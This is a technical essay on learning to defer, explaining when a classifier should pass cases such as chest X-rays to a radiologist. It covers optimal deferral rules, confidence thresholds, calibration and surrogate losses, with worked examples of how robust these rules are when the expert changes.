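# Tailoring AI deferral to one expert or keeping it robust when the expert changes

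## How a model hands cases to a human expert

In deferral, an automated classifier decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and moderators screen the rest. They expect a similar arrangement in radiology, where software would sort chest X-rays and a radiologist would read the ones it passes on. Learning to defer, or learned deferral, is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose which cases to hand over, using recorded decisions of the people who will receive them.

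Those recorded decisions come from a particular expert. A designer can fit the system to that expert's strengths and weaknesses, which can raise the combined accuracy of model and expert while that expert stays. Or the designer can have the model hand over cases where its confidence is low, which requires no knowledge of the expert and no refitting when the expert changes.

Under deferral, either the AI or the human decides each case alone. An advisory system instead shows its prediction to the human, who decides every case. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people rely too much on such advice when the AI is wrong, and that the combination rarely does better than the human or the AI alone.

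### The two parts and how to score them

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hospital with a radiology rota. After a technician takes an image, the system either makes the diagnosis itself or passes the image to whichever radiologist is on call.

Such a system has two parts. The classifier, written h, takes an image x and returns a label, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The deferral rule, written r, takes the same image and returns 0 to keep the classifier's label or 1 to let the radiologist decide. Many papers call the deferral rule a "rejector", a term from older work in which the system turned cases away regardless of who would handle them.

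Scoring the model or the expert requires a correct answer that doesn't come from that expert. In the chest X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the reference label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert's decision is the reading of a single radiologist outside that group. If the expert's own reading were the reference label, the expert would be right by definition and the best policy would be to defer every case.

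The classifier is right on case x with probability a(x), and the expert is right with probability e(x). Both are averages over all the cases that look like x to the system, which matters more for the expert because the expert may have other information. A radiologist may know the patient's history or have the patient in the room, while the system has only the image. So e(x) is the radiologist's success rate over all patients whose images look like this one, whatever else the radiologist knew about each. It can therefore exceed the accuracy of any classifier that uses the image alone.

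Team accuracy is the share of all cases that end up with the correct label, whoever supplied it:

team accuracy = average over cases of [(1 − r(x)) · a(x) + r(x) · e(x)]

Standalone accuracy is the average of a(x) over all cases, or how accurate the classifier would be if it decided every case. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, those with r(x) = 0. None of the three measures (team accuracy, standalone accuracy and coverage) determines the others. For example, a system with zero coverage and an excellent radiologist has excellent team accuracy but saves no work. Standalone accuracy is also easily confused with the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps. A deferral rule that keeps only the easy images raises accuracy on the kept cases without improving the classifier.

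### When to defer

Suppose first that calling the radiologist costs nothing. In the formula for team accuracy, each case contributes a(x) if the classifier keeps it and e(x) if it goes to the expert. The choice on one case has no effect on the contribution of any other, so the best policy simply takes the larger number every time:

defer when e(x) ≥ a(x)

(At a tie it makes no difference, and the usual convention is to defer.) Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the case where the classifier is also as good as the inputs allow, so that a(x) is the true probability of the most likely label. The comparison doesn't need that much, though. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the optimal rule for a fixed classifier of any quality, which is the position of a hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it. They also put a price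 c on each call to the expert. Their rule is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the expected losses are 1 − a(x) and 1 − e(x), the difference between them is e(x) − a(x), and the rule becomes

defer when e(x) ≥ a(x) + c

The penalty for consulting the radiologist, c, is measured in the same units as errors. If c = 0.02, consulting the radiologist is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by at least two percentage points. The penalty may also vary from case to case, as Mozannar and Sontag allow, if some images take much longer to read than others.

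Departments often have a limit on the radiologist's hours but no agreed price for them. Mozannar and colleagues model this limit as a cap on the share of cases that the system may defer. The solution has the same form as before. The system ranks cases by the expert's advantage, e(x) − a(x), and defers from the top until it reaches the cap or the advantage falls to zero. The advantage at the stopping point takes the place of c.

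The rule compares the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's, e(x), so neither the difficulty of a case nor the classifier's uncertainty is enough to decide who handles it. If the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on an image and the radiologist has a 60% chance, the classifier should keep the image, even though it is hard for both. If the classifier has a 95% chance and the radiologist 99%, the image should go to the radiologist, even though it is easy for both, as long as the penalty for deferring is below four points.

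### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

The mathematics is older than the interest in human experts. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied machines that read printed characters blurred by deteriorating print or device noise. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered minimizing the error rate at a given rejection rate. The follow-up, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the general relation between the two rates, which gives the number of errors a system avoids by rejecting more.

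When a model has a reject option, the cases it rejects leave the system. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) represents the output for such a case with an empty symbol. It mentions that a human expert may then handle the case, but its basic definition doesn't include the expert's accuracy. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty c, and the optimal rule is to predict only when the model's confidence is at least 1 − c.

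Chow's rule is the deferral rule with e(x) set to 1. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) states that Chow's rule is optimal when the second decider is never wrong. A human expert is sometimes wrong, and more often on some kinds of case than on others.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) built their proposal in *Predict Responsibly* on that gap and named the approach learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A model trained to reject would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty, and its confidence alone can't show this.

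They also proved that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, the two problems have the same objective once one adjusts the penalty for passing. In the notation above, if the expert has constant accuracy e₀, the optimal rule is to defer when a(x) ≤ e₀ − c, which is a threshold on the classifier's chance of being right. I think this is the most useful result in the early literature for anyone choosing between the two designs.

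Knowing the expert helps only if e(x) varies, meaning the expert is better at some cases than others.

Madras and colleagues treated the decision-maker as a fixed black box outside the designer's control. They noted, however, that a designer could sample training decisions from many decision-makers rather than one, which is directly relevant when staff change. They cited research suggesting that decision-makers share common tendencies, so a model trained on some of them might carry over to others. How far it carries over depends on how much of e(x) the experts have in common, which varies between workplaces.

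Mozannar and Sontag argued instead that the learned model should adapt to the underlying human expert. They extended the method from two labels to any number and gave a training objective whose ideal solution is the optimal rule above. Much of the later work starts from their formulation.

### Whose accuracy is e(x)?

The designer has to estimate both a(x) and e(x). Estimating a(x) requires a set of images with reference labels, and the estimate remains usable when the staff changes because the classifier stays the same. Estimating e(x) requires images that a particular radiologist has read, and the estimate describes that radiologist. If she leaves, the hospital can't assume that it also describes her replacement.

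Tailor and colleagues point out that if a system is customised to one doctor, the hospital has to bring an entirely new system online when she goes off duty and another replaces her, for example when a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage or a new colleague joins. They rewrite the optimal rule with the expert as an explicit input, so that the system compares a(x) with the accuracy of the person on duty. The best possible classifier is the same for every expert, and only the deferral rule changes.

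The same expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. An estimate of e(x) from the early readings would overstate their accuracy later in the morning, at least on healthy patients. The paper notes that most existing systems nevertheless assume the expert doesn't change.

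An invented example with three groups of cases illustrates the problem. The system can identify a case's group from the input, and all cases within a group are alike.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Model is right on | 95% | 75% | 70% | 86% |
| Expert 1 is right on | 90% | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| Expert 2 is right on | 90% | 60% | 95% | 85% |

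The last column weights each group by its share. For the model, 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. For expert 1 the sum is 0.54 + 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.85, and for expert 2 it is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.19 = 0.85. A hospital that kept only overall scores would see no difference between the two experts and would rate the model slightly better than either.

With expert 1 on duty and no penalty for deferring, the optimal rule hands over group B, where she is right on 95% of cases and the model on 75%, and keeps A and C. It still hands over B with a penalty of up to 0.20 per deferred case. With expert 2 on duty, the rule keeps A and B and hands over C, for any penalty up to 0.25. The model's accuracy is the same with either expert.

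This setup assumes that the system doesn't affect an expert's accuracy on a given case. Expert 1 is right on 95% of group B whether the system sends her ten or two hundred of those cases a day, and whether or not she knows that a model passed them on. Real experts' accuracy may vary with these conditions. Mou and colleagues mention work by Zhang and colleagues that models an expert's accuracy as a function of cumulative workload, and in that setting a deferral rule changes the e(x) it relies on. Holding e(x) fixed excludes that feedback, so the remaining problems come from who the expert is and how much the designer knows about them. If expert 2 takes over and nobody refits the rule, the system keeps sending group B to a person who is right on 60% of it, while the model would have been right on 75%.

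## Deferring on the model's confidence alone

A rule fitted to expert 1 fails under expert 2 because it contains an estimate of expert 1's accuracy. The designer can leave that estimate out, let the model decide every case where its confidence passes a threshold, and send the rest to whoever is on duty. Soen and colleagues describe this method, called selective prediction, as perhaps the simplest approach to deferral. A hospital can set it up before recording any of its radiologists' readings. A tailored rule has to improve on selective prediction by enough to justify collecting the expert's decisions and keeping them up to date.

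### Building the rule

The designer first trains the classifier for accuracy on labelled cases, without using any expert's decisions. A neural network gives each possible label a raw score, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the usual measure of confidence. More elaborate measures exist, but this one was often hard to beat in a large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, cited by Rabanser and Papernot (2025) in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

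Raw confidence is often too high, so the designer calibrates it next. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number T before the softmax. The designer chooses T using labelled cases kept out of training, and a T above 1 lowers the confidence.

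The designer then ranks a further set of labelled cases by confidence. Each possible threshold τ splits this ranking into cases the model keeps, whose share is the coverage, and cases it defers. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard formula for the errors among the kept cases:

selective risk(τ) = (errors among cases with confidence ≥ τ) ÷ (cases with confidence ≥ τ)

Selective risk is the error rate on the cases the model keeps, and plotting it against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In the invented example with three groups, a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.95 on group A, 0.75 on B and 0.70 on C, so the curve has only three points:

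| Threshold | Deferred groups | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 100% | 14% |
| 0.72 | C | 80% | 10% |
| 0.85 | B and C | 60% | 5% |

A department whose radiologist can read 40% of the images would choose a threshold of 0.85, while one that tolerates a 10% error rate on automated cases would choose 0.72. Either department can change its threshold later without retraining anything.

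The curve is estimated from a sample, so the threshold will miss its target somewhat. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that coverage is typically off by about √(coverage × (1 − coverage) ÷ m), where m is the number of validation cases. For a coverage target of 60%, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 2 with 500.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always make the kept cases more accurate. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), it does so if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. The designer can check this by sorting held-out cases into bands. Doku did this with records of 10,000 hospital stays, which a model assigned to twelve care pathways. Accuracy rose from each band to the next, from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest. Thresholds were still of limited practical use, because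 a threshold of 0.8 kept only 3% of the stays, at 93% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.4 kept 23%, at 64% accuracy.

### What calibration can and can't fix

Rabanser and Papernot judge a curve by comparing it with a perfect ordering, in which the model keeps every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. With that ordering, a model with 86% standalone accuracy could keep 86% of cases without error. The model in the example already has a 5% error rate at 60% coverage, although its inputs allow no better ranking.

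They trace the shortfall to several sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a classifier too weak for the task, a poor ranking, small samples, and practical flaws such as incomplete training or a change in the data. Calibration does little to improve the ranking, because any correction that maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the cases in the same order. At a given coverage, the model therefore defers the same cases as before.

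Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are more than two labels. Rabanser and Papernot construct two cases with confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such swaps need finely tuned scores and are rare. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three different networks but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most.

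How much calibration matters therefore depends on how the designer sets the threshold. To defer the 40% of cases with the lowest confidence, the designer only needs the model's confidence to rank the cases. But if the designer computes the threshold from the losses assigned to errors and deferrals, a confidence of 0.85 has to mean an 85% chance of being right.

### Deriving Chow's rule

Chow's rule is the standard way to compute a threshold from costs. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection c, whatever the case. If the model keeps case x, its best choice is the most probable label, which is wrong with probability 1 − a(x), so the expected cost is also 1 − a(x). Rejecting costs c. As with deferral, the system does best by taking the cheaper option on each case, so it should reject when

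1 − a(x) > c, which is the same as a(x) < 1 − c

With c = 0.15, the threshold is 0.85. When there are two possible labels, the more probable one always has at least a 50% chance, so the system never rejects anything if c is 0.5 or more.

A human expert can also be wrong, so the expected loss from deferring a case is c plus the expert's chance of error. If the expert's accuracy is a constant e₀, this gives the confidence threshold e₀ − c, as in Madras and colleagues' result.

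A confidence threshold of 0.85 can represent either a perfect expert with a penalty of 0.15 for each case deferred, or an expert who is right 85% of the time with no penalty for deferring. A designer who picks 0.85 has made some such assumption about the expert, perhaps without noticing.

A threshold is also the best way to use confidence under fairly general conditions. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap language model that can pass questions to a more expensive one. They compared all rules that use only the cheap model's confidence, including rules that defer only at middling confidence. They found that a single threshold is optimal if the cheap model's error rate never rises with its confidence and the expensive model's error rate is the same at every level of that confidence.

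The second condition follows from the assumption that the two models' errors are independent. This assumption is strong, because a question that one model gets wrong is often hard for the other. Similarly, a blurred X-ray that a model misreads is often hard for a radiologist.

### When confidence puts the cases in the right order

Chow's rule assumes that the expert is equally likely to be right on every deferred case. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues at Google Research examined when deferring on confidence alone still picks out the right cases without that assumption. They studied a small model that passes cases to a larger one, but their Lemma 4.1 uses only the accuracy of each, so it also holds when the larger model is replaced by a human expert.

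The model's lead over the expert on case x is a(x) − e(x). According to the lemma, if sorting the cases by a(x) gives the same order as sorting them by the lead, the confidence rule achieves the same team accuracy as the optimal rule, whatever share of cases the system defers.

Deferring a case changes expected accuracy on it by e(x) − a(x), so team accuracy depends only on the model's standalone accuracy and its leads on the deferred cases. Suppose 20% of cases are deferred. The optimal rule defers the 20% with the smallest lead, and the confidence rule defers the 20% with the lowest a(x). If ranking cases by lead and by a(x) gives the same order, both rules defer the same cases, so the confidence rule is optimal. The same argument works for any share.

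An expert with constant accuracy always satisfies the condition, because subtracting the same number from every a(x) doesn't change their order. Jitkrittum and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits, pairing a tiny network with a highly accurate large one. Confidence deferral was competitive with rules they trained on the large network's behaviour.

The lemma doesn't require the expert's accuracy to be constant. She may do worse on the cases the model finds hard, as long as her accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. If e(x) = 0.6 + 0.4 · a(x), for example, the model's lead is 0.6 · a(x) − 0.6, which still rises with a(x). This makes the confidence rule more plausible for human experts than Chow's assumption suggests, because a radiologist needn't be equally accurate on every case.

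Experts 1 and 2 in the example both violate the condition. Deferring on confidence sends them group C first, then B, then A. The model's lead over expert 1 is −0.20 on B, 0.05 on A and 0.10 on C, so C should go to her last. Its lead over expert 2 is −0.25 on C, 0.05 on A and 0.15 on B, so C is correctly first, but A should come before B.

A trained deferral rule can correct the order only if the input helps predict where the expert goes wrong. If it doesn't, the best estimate of e(x) is the expert's average, which is the same for every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that the trained rule then reduces to confidence deferral.

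### Three failures

Low confidence shows that the model may be wrong, but not whether someone else would be right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore trains its deferral rule to find cases that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. In three situations where this difference matters, Jitkrittum and colleagues compared confidence deferral with rules trained on both models' results.

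The small network had learned all the classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection. The larger network had been trained on every training image from the 119 dog classes, plus 100%, 4% or 2% of the remaining images. At 100% it was a generalist, and taking its confidence into account improved little on deferring by the small network's confidence alone. At 4% and 2% it was a dog specialist, and deferring by the small network's confidence alone did clearly worse because it kept sending the specialist images without dogs. The specialist's confidence was also an imperfect guide, since it could be high for such images.

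The trained rules were small networks that used only the first model's output probabilities and were fitted on 10,000 held-out images. They learned to defer mainly images of dogs. When the specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its errors were harder to predict, and one of the trained rules did well on the images used to fit it but poorly on new ones. To fit such a rule to a radiologist, a hospital would need her reading of every image used for fitting.

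**Label noise.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images from 0, 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, then trained both networks on the resulting data. The small network had low confidence on images from the corrupted classes, so the confidence rule deferred them to the larger network. The larger network did no better on these images, so deferring them did not help. A trained rule could learn not to defer such images and to defer others instead. The same pattern appeared on another image set with real mislabelling, at a noise rate of 60%.

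The distribution shift experiments gave 500 training images to each of 100, 50 or 25 CIFAR-100 classes and 50 images to each of the others. The test set contained all classes equally. When all 100 classes had 500 images, there was no shift, and the trained rules gained little or nothing over deferring on confidence alone. Their advantage grew as the number fell to 50 and then 25, because the larger network was more accurate on the rare classes and the trained rules learned to defer those images to it.

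The second decider in all these experiments is a neural network, and some of the results apply to people better than others. The specialist result applies most directly, because it depends only on e(x) varying from case to case, which is how experts 1 and 2 differ. The noise result applies less well, because both networks learned from the same corrupted labels, whereas a radiologist who trained elsewhere may read those images well. It does apply to images that nobody could read correctly, where deferring wastes the radiologist's time. A person might be better or worse than the model on rare classes, and an experiment with two networks can't show which.

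### When the cases change instead of the expert

Confidence deferral needs no refitting when a new radiologist arrives, but it can become less reliable when the images change. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruption, and on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Accuracy on the cases the model kept fell further below the ideal curve as the shift grew stronger. More of the model's errors had high confidence, so they would not be deferred to an expert.

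Doku found that the benefit of dropping uncertain predictions depends on the type of shift. The experiment predicted film ratings and measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings for a user or film. When the test users were new, the typical error fell at each step as more predictions were dropped, from 1.057 rating points with none dropped to 1.012 with the least certain 25% dropped. When the test ratings instead came from a later period, dropping 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. A count of old ratings measures how much data there is and doesn't measure changes in taste. Disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

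These results come from rating predictions in a single-author preprint, so they are weak evidence about radiology. They are still a reason to check the confidence rule on recent cases, which the hospital can do without knowing anything about its experts.

### What the threshold assumes about the expert

Suppose a third expert joins the rota who is right on 65% of cases in every group. The table gives team accuracy for each threshold and expert:

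| Threshold | Deferred groups | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.72 | C | 84% | 91% | 85% |
| 0.85 | B and C | 88% | 88% | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the team is 88% accurate with either expert 1 or expert 2, two points above the model alone, so the hospital can swap them without losing accuracy. At 0.72, the same swap changes team accuracy by seven points. The confidence rule therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a change of expert, even though it ignores who the expert is. It is robust at 0.85 because it sends both B and C to the expert, and each expert's higher accuracy on one group offsets their lower accuracy on the other.

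With expert 3, a threshold of 0.85 lowers team accuracy to 83%, three points below the model alone. The loss comes entirely from using a threshold that suits a better expert. Expert 3 has constant accuracy, so by Lemma 4.1 confidence orders the cases perfectly. Chow's threshold for this expert is 0.65, which would defer nothing.

*System Switch* (2026) shows the same thing in experiments with pairs of models, where a fast model hands its least confident decisions to a slower one. When one well-trained fast model deferred to a weaker partner, accuracy never rose above the fast model's own, although it was higher than with random deferral. Expert 3 fits this pattern, since deferring a random 40% of cases to this expert would give about 78% accuracy, compared with 83% for the confidence rule and 86% for no deferral.

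Deferring occasionally to a weaker partner may still help. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports one model that answered 92.7% of questions correctly and a second that answered 87.5% correctly. Deferring to the second model on the 10% of questions where the first was least confident gave 93.4% accuracy, while deferring on 50% gave 87.7%, barely above the second model alone. The gain at 10% is too small to rely on. The paper claims no difference from the first model alone, and for another version of the model, the same step lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

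How much a weak expert can contribute depends on how well confidence isolates the model's errors. *Gatekeeper* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the system defers only the cases the model would get wrong. Even expert 3 would then raise team accuracy to about 95%, by correcting 65% of the model's errors, which make up 14% of cases. The actual rule gets 83% because the model would have got most of the cases in B and C right.

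Evaluations often hide this problem by assuming a perfect human. Li and Passonneau (2024), in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, studied automatic marking of students' written science answers and scored every deferred answer as correct. On about 6,000 answers about electricity, a confidence threshold raised accuracy from 77.8% to 80.1% while deferring 5.4% of the answers. These figures imply that the classifier was already right on a little over half of the answers it deferred, so deferring them would help only if a human marker did better than that. On a set of statistics answers, one classifier's threshold deferred every answer, so the reported accuracy was 100%. Human markers agreed only moderately well on those answers (kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

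A hospital can replace the assumption of a perfect expert with a fairly modest measurement. For any deferral rule,

change in team accuracy = share deferred × (expert's accuracy on deferred cases − model's accuracy on deferred cases)

At a threshold of 0.85 the model is right on 72.5% of the deferred cases, so the rule helps with any expert who averages more than that on B and C together. Experts 1 and 2 average 77.5%, and expert 3 averages 65%. The hospital needs to estimate only this average, whereas a tailored rule would have to learn how the expert's errors divide between B and C. With 100 deferred cases the standard error of the average is about 4 points, too large to distinguish 77.5% from 72.5% reliably, and with 400 cases it is about 2 points. Each case also needs a reference label that didn't come from the expert.

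## Fitting the deferral rule to one expert

With expert 1 on duty, the best confidence threshold gives 88% team accuracy and sends her 40% of the cases. The optimal rule, which defers only group B, gives 90% accuracy (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90) and sends her 20%. No confidence threshold can produce this rule, because the model is less confident on C than on B. The designer needs expert 1's past decisions to find the optimal rule.

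The designer can tailor the system to the expert to different degrees. The mildest option is to train the classifier on reference labels alone, freeze it, and fit only the deferral rule to her decisions. The designer can go further by using a joint loss to train the classifier and the rule together on her decisions. Giving less weight in that loss to cases the expert gets right focuses the classifier's training on those she gets wrong. If she leaves, a hospital with a frozen classifier has to replace only the rule, but one that trained jointly also has a classifier shaped by her decisions, which may be less accurate on its own.

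### A loss with an extra "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag trained the system with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of team errors on past cases. Minimising that number directly is difficult because a small change to a network's parameters usually leaves it exactly the same, so it provides no direction for adjusting them.

Each training record contains an image x, its reference label y and the expert's decision m. A network that chooses among K labels gets one more output for "defer", written ⊥, and the softmax turns all K + 1 raw scores into probabilities. The loss on one record is

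loss = −log p_y(x) − [m = y] · log p_⊥(x)

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong.

The first term is the usual training loss for a classifier, and it falls as the correct label gets more probability. The second term falls as "defer" gets more probability, but it applies only to records where the expert was right. On those records the two terms compete, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Where the expert was wrong, only the first term applies, and reducing it takes probability away from "defer".

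Once trained, the system picks the output with the highest score, and if that output is "defer", it sends the case to the expert. The method needs only one extra output and a different loss function.

### Why this loss gives the optimal rule

Consider all the cases that look like x to the system. Let η_y be the share of them whose correct label is y, and let e be the share that the expert gets right. The average loss over these cases is

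−(sum over labels of η_y · log p_y) − e · log p_⊥

Each output has a weight w: η_y for label y, and e for "defer". The label weights add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + e. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't reduce the loss. Raising p slightly lowers −w · log p at the rate w/p, so w/p must be the same for every output. Each probability is then its weight divided by a common number, and that number has to be 1 + e for the probabilities to add up to 1:

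p_y = η_y / (1 + e) and p_⊥ = e / (1 + e)

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" has the highest probability exactly when e is at least the largest η_y. If the classifier is as good as its inputs allow, the largest η_y is a(x), and this is the optimal rule of deferring when e(x) ≥ a(x).

For expert 1, with two possible labels, the probabilities are:

| Group | More likely label | Other label | Defer | Decision |
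|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | keep |
| B | 0.385 | 0.128 | 0.487 | defer |
| C | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | keep |

The margin on group A is so small that a network scoring "defer" only three points too high there would send the expert an additional 60% of all cases.

Mozannar and Sontag call a loss with this property consistent. Consistency describes the ideal solution, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Real networks are limited, so researchers also study a stricter property. Suppose the designer's chosen family of models, H, contains a classifier and rule that would make no team errors. A loss is "realizable H-consistent" if minimising it within H finds such a pair. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the softmax loss above lacks this property.

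### Giving less weight to cases the expert gets right

Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training using an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate labels with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A line fitted to all the cases classifies neither group well, so the best plan is to send the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

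The joint loss doesn't necessarily find this plan, because its first term still applies to every record, including those the expert gets right. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on simulated data of this kind, it did no better than fitting a model of the labels and a model of the expert separately. They therefore added a parameter α:

loss = −w · log p_y(x) − [m = y] · log p_⊥(x), where w = α if the expert was right and 1 if she was wrong

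Setting α to 1 gives the original loss. At α = 0, the network isn't trained to fit the label on cases the expert gets right, and training on those cases only raises the probability of "defer". In the simulation, this setting came close to the best possible plan.

The loss is consistent only at α = 1, and a lower value can change the decisions greatly in the running example. Suppose that α = 0.5 and that, within each group, expert 1 is equally likely to be right whichever label is correct. The weight on each label falls from η_y to η_y · (1 − e/2), so the network defers when e ≥ a · (1 − e/2). On group A, e is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52. On group C, e is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The network therefore defers every case, and team accuracy falls to expert 1's 85%.

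Group B still has the largest gap between the "defer" score and the best label's score, so the designer can correct this by requiring the "defer" score to exceed the best label's score by some margin. Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing the margin and α together. Their procedure first trains the network on about 80% of the training data, with α = 1 or an ordinary classification loss. It then fine-tunes the network on the rest for each candidate α between 0 and 10, and keeps the combination of α and margin with the best team accuracy on a validation set, which must also include the expert's decisions.

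### Estimating how often the expert is right

If deferral carries a penalty c, the system has to compare e(x) with a(x) + c, so it needs an estimate of e(x). In principle, the softmax loss provides one. At the minimum of the loss, p_⊥ = e / (1 + e), so e = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥). On group B this gives 0.487 / 0.513 = 0.95, the correct value.

However, the formula gives a valid probability only if p_⊥ is at most 0.5, and the softmax allows any value up to 1. If p_⊥ is 0.6, the expert's estimated accuracy is 150%. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) tested the formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images from five classes and 20% of images from the other five. The estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

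Their alternative replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. Write g for a raw score and φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is near zero when z is large and positive and grows as z becomes negative. The one-versus-all loss on a record is

loss = φ(g_y) + (sum over the other labels k of φ(−g_k)) + φ(g_⊥) if the expert was right, or φ(−g_⊥) if she was wrong

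The last term depends only on the "defer" score. Averaged over cases that look like x, it is e · φ(g_⊥) + (1 − e) · φ(−g_⊥), and it is smallest when

1 / (1 + exp(−g_⊥)) = e

The left-hand side lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is always a valid probability. The same calculation turns each label's score into an estimate of η_y. Converting scores to probabilities preserves their order, so picking the highest score is again the optimal rule.

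In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.01 percentage points with the one-versus-all loss. With the softmax loss it was 7.58 points, even after Verma and Nalisnick capped the estimates at 1. They also tested both losses on about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The expert was a neural network with access to patient information, such as age, that the classifier didn't have. The one-versus-all estimates of the expert's error were again more accurate.

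The one-versus-all loss has drawbacks too. Its label probabilities needn't add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that it may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others. Another option is to repair the softmax. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes work that traces the softmax's invalid probabilities to treating "defer" symmetrically with the labels, and that proposes an asymmetric softmax.

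If deferral carries no penalty, a designer can use either loss, because only the order of the scores matters. If there is a penalty, or if staff will see the estimated risk of an expert error, the one-versus-all estimate is safer.

### Fitting a rule over a frozen classifier

A hospital that bought its classifier can't use a joint loss, but it can still fit a deferral rule to its radiologist. When there is one expert and deferring has no price, *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) reduces the problem to binary classification. Deferring makes no difference to the outcome on records where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong. The designer can drop those records and train a classifier on the rest to predict, from the image, which of the two was right. Among the remaining records that look like x, the expert is right more often than the model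 exactly when e(x) > a(x).

This also shows how little a typical reading contributes. Suppose the model's errors and expert 1's errors are independent within each group. Of 1,000 images that she reads, only about 231 have exactly one of the two right:

| Group | Images read | Exactly one is right | Expert 1 is the one who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 84 | 27 |
| B | 200 | 55 | 48 |
| C | 200 | 92 | 36 |

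Group B is the only group in which the expert beats the model on most of these images, so the fitted rule defers group B to her. The other 769 readings don't affect the fit.

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that building a fixed price for deferring into either joint loss can make the classifier learn its labels poorly. It proposed two methods that instead keep the price out of the classifier's training. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes later attempts to fix the problem.

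Their threshold correction trains one network to estimate both the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, as if deferral carried no penalty. The system then defers when the estimated e(x) exceeds the estimated a(x) by c, and the designer can change c without retraining. The network learns the labels with the usual classification loss and the expert's errors with the one-versus-all term, but both parts share internal features, so the expert's decisions can still influence the classifier. A hospital that wants to prevent this has to estimate e(x) with a separate network.

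The other method freezes the label scores and trains only a deferral score r(x), with the loss

loss = [model wrong] · φ(r) + ([expert wrong] + c) · φ(−r)

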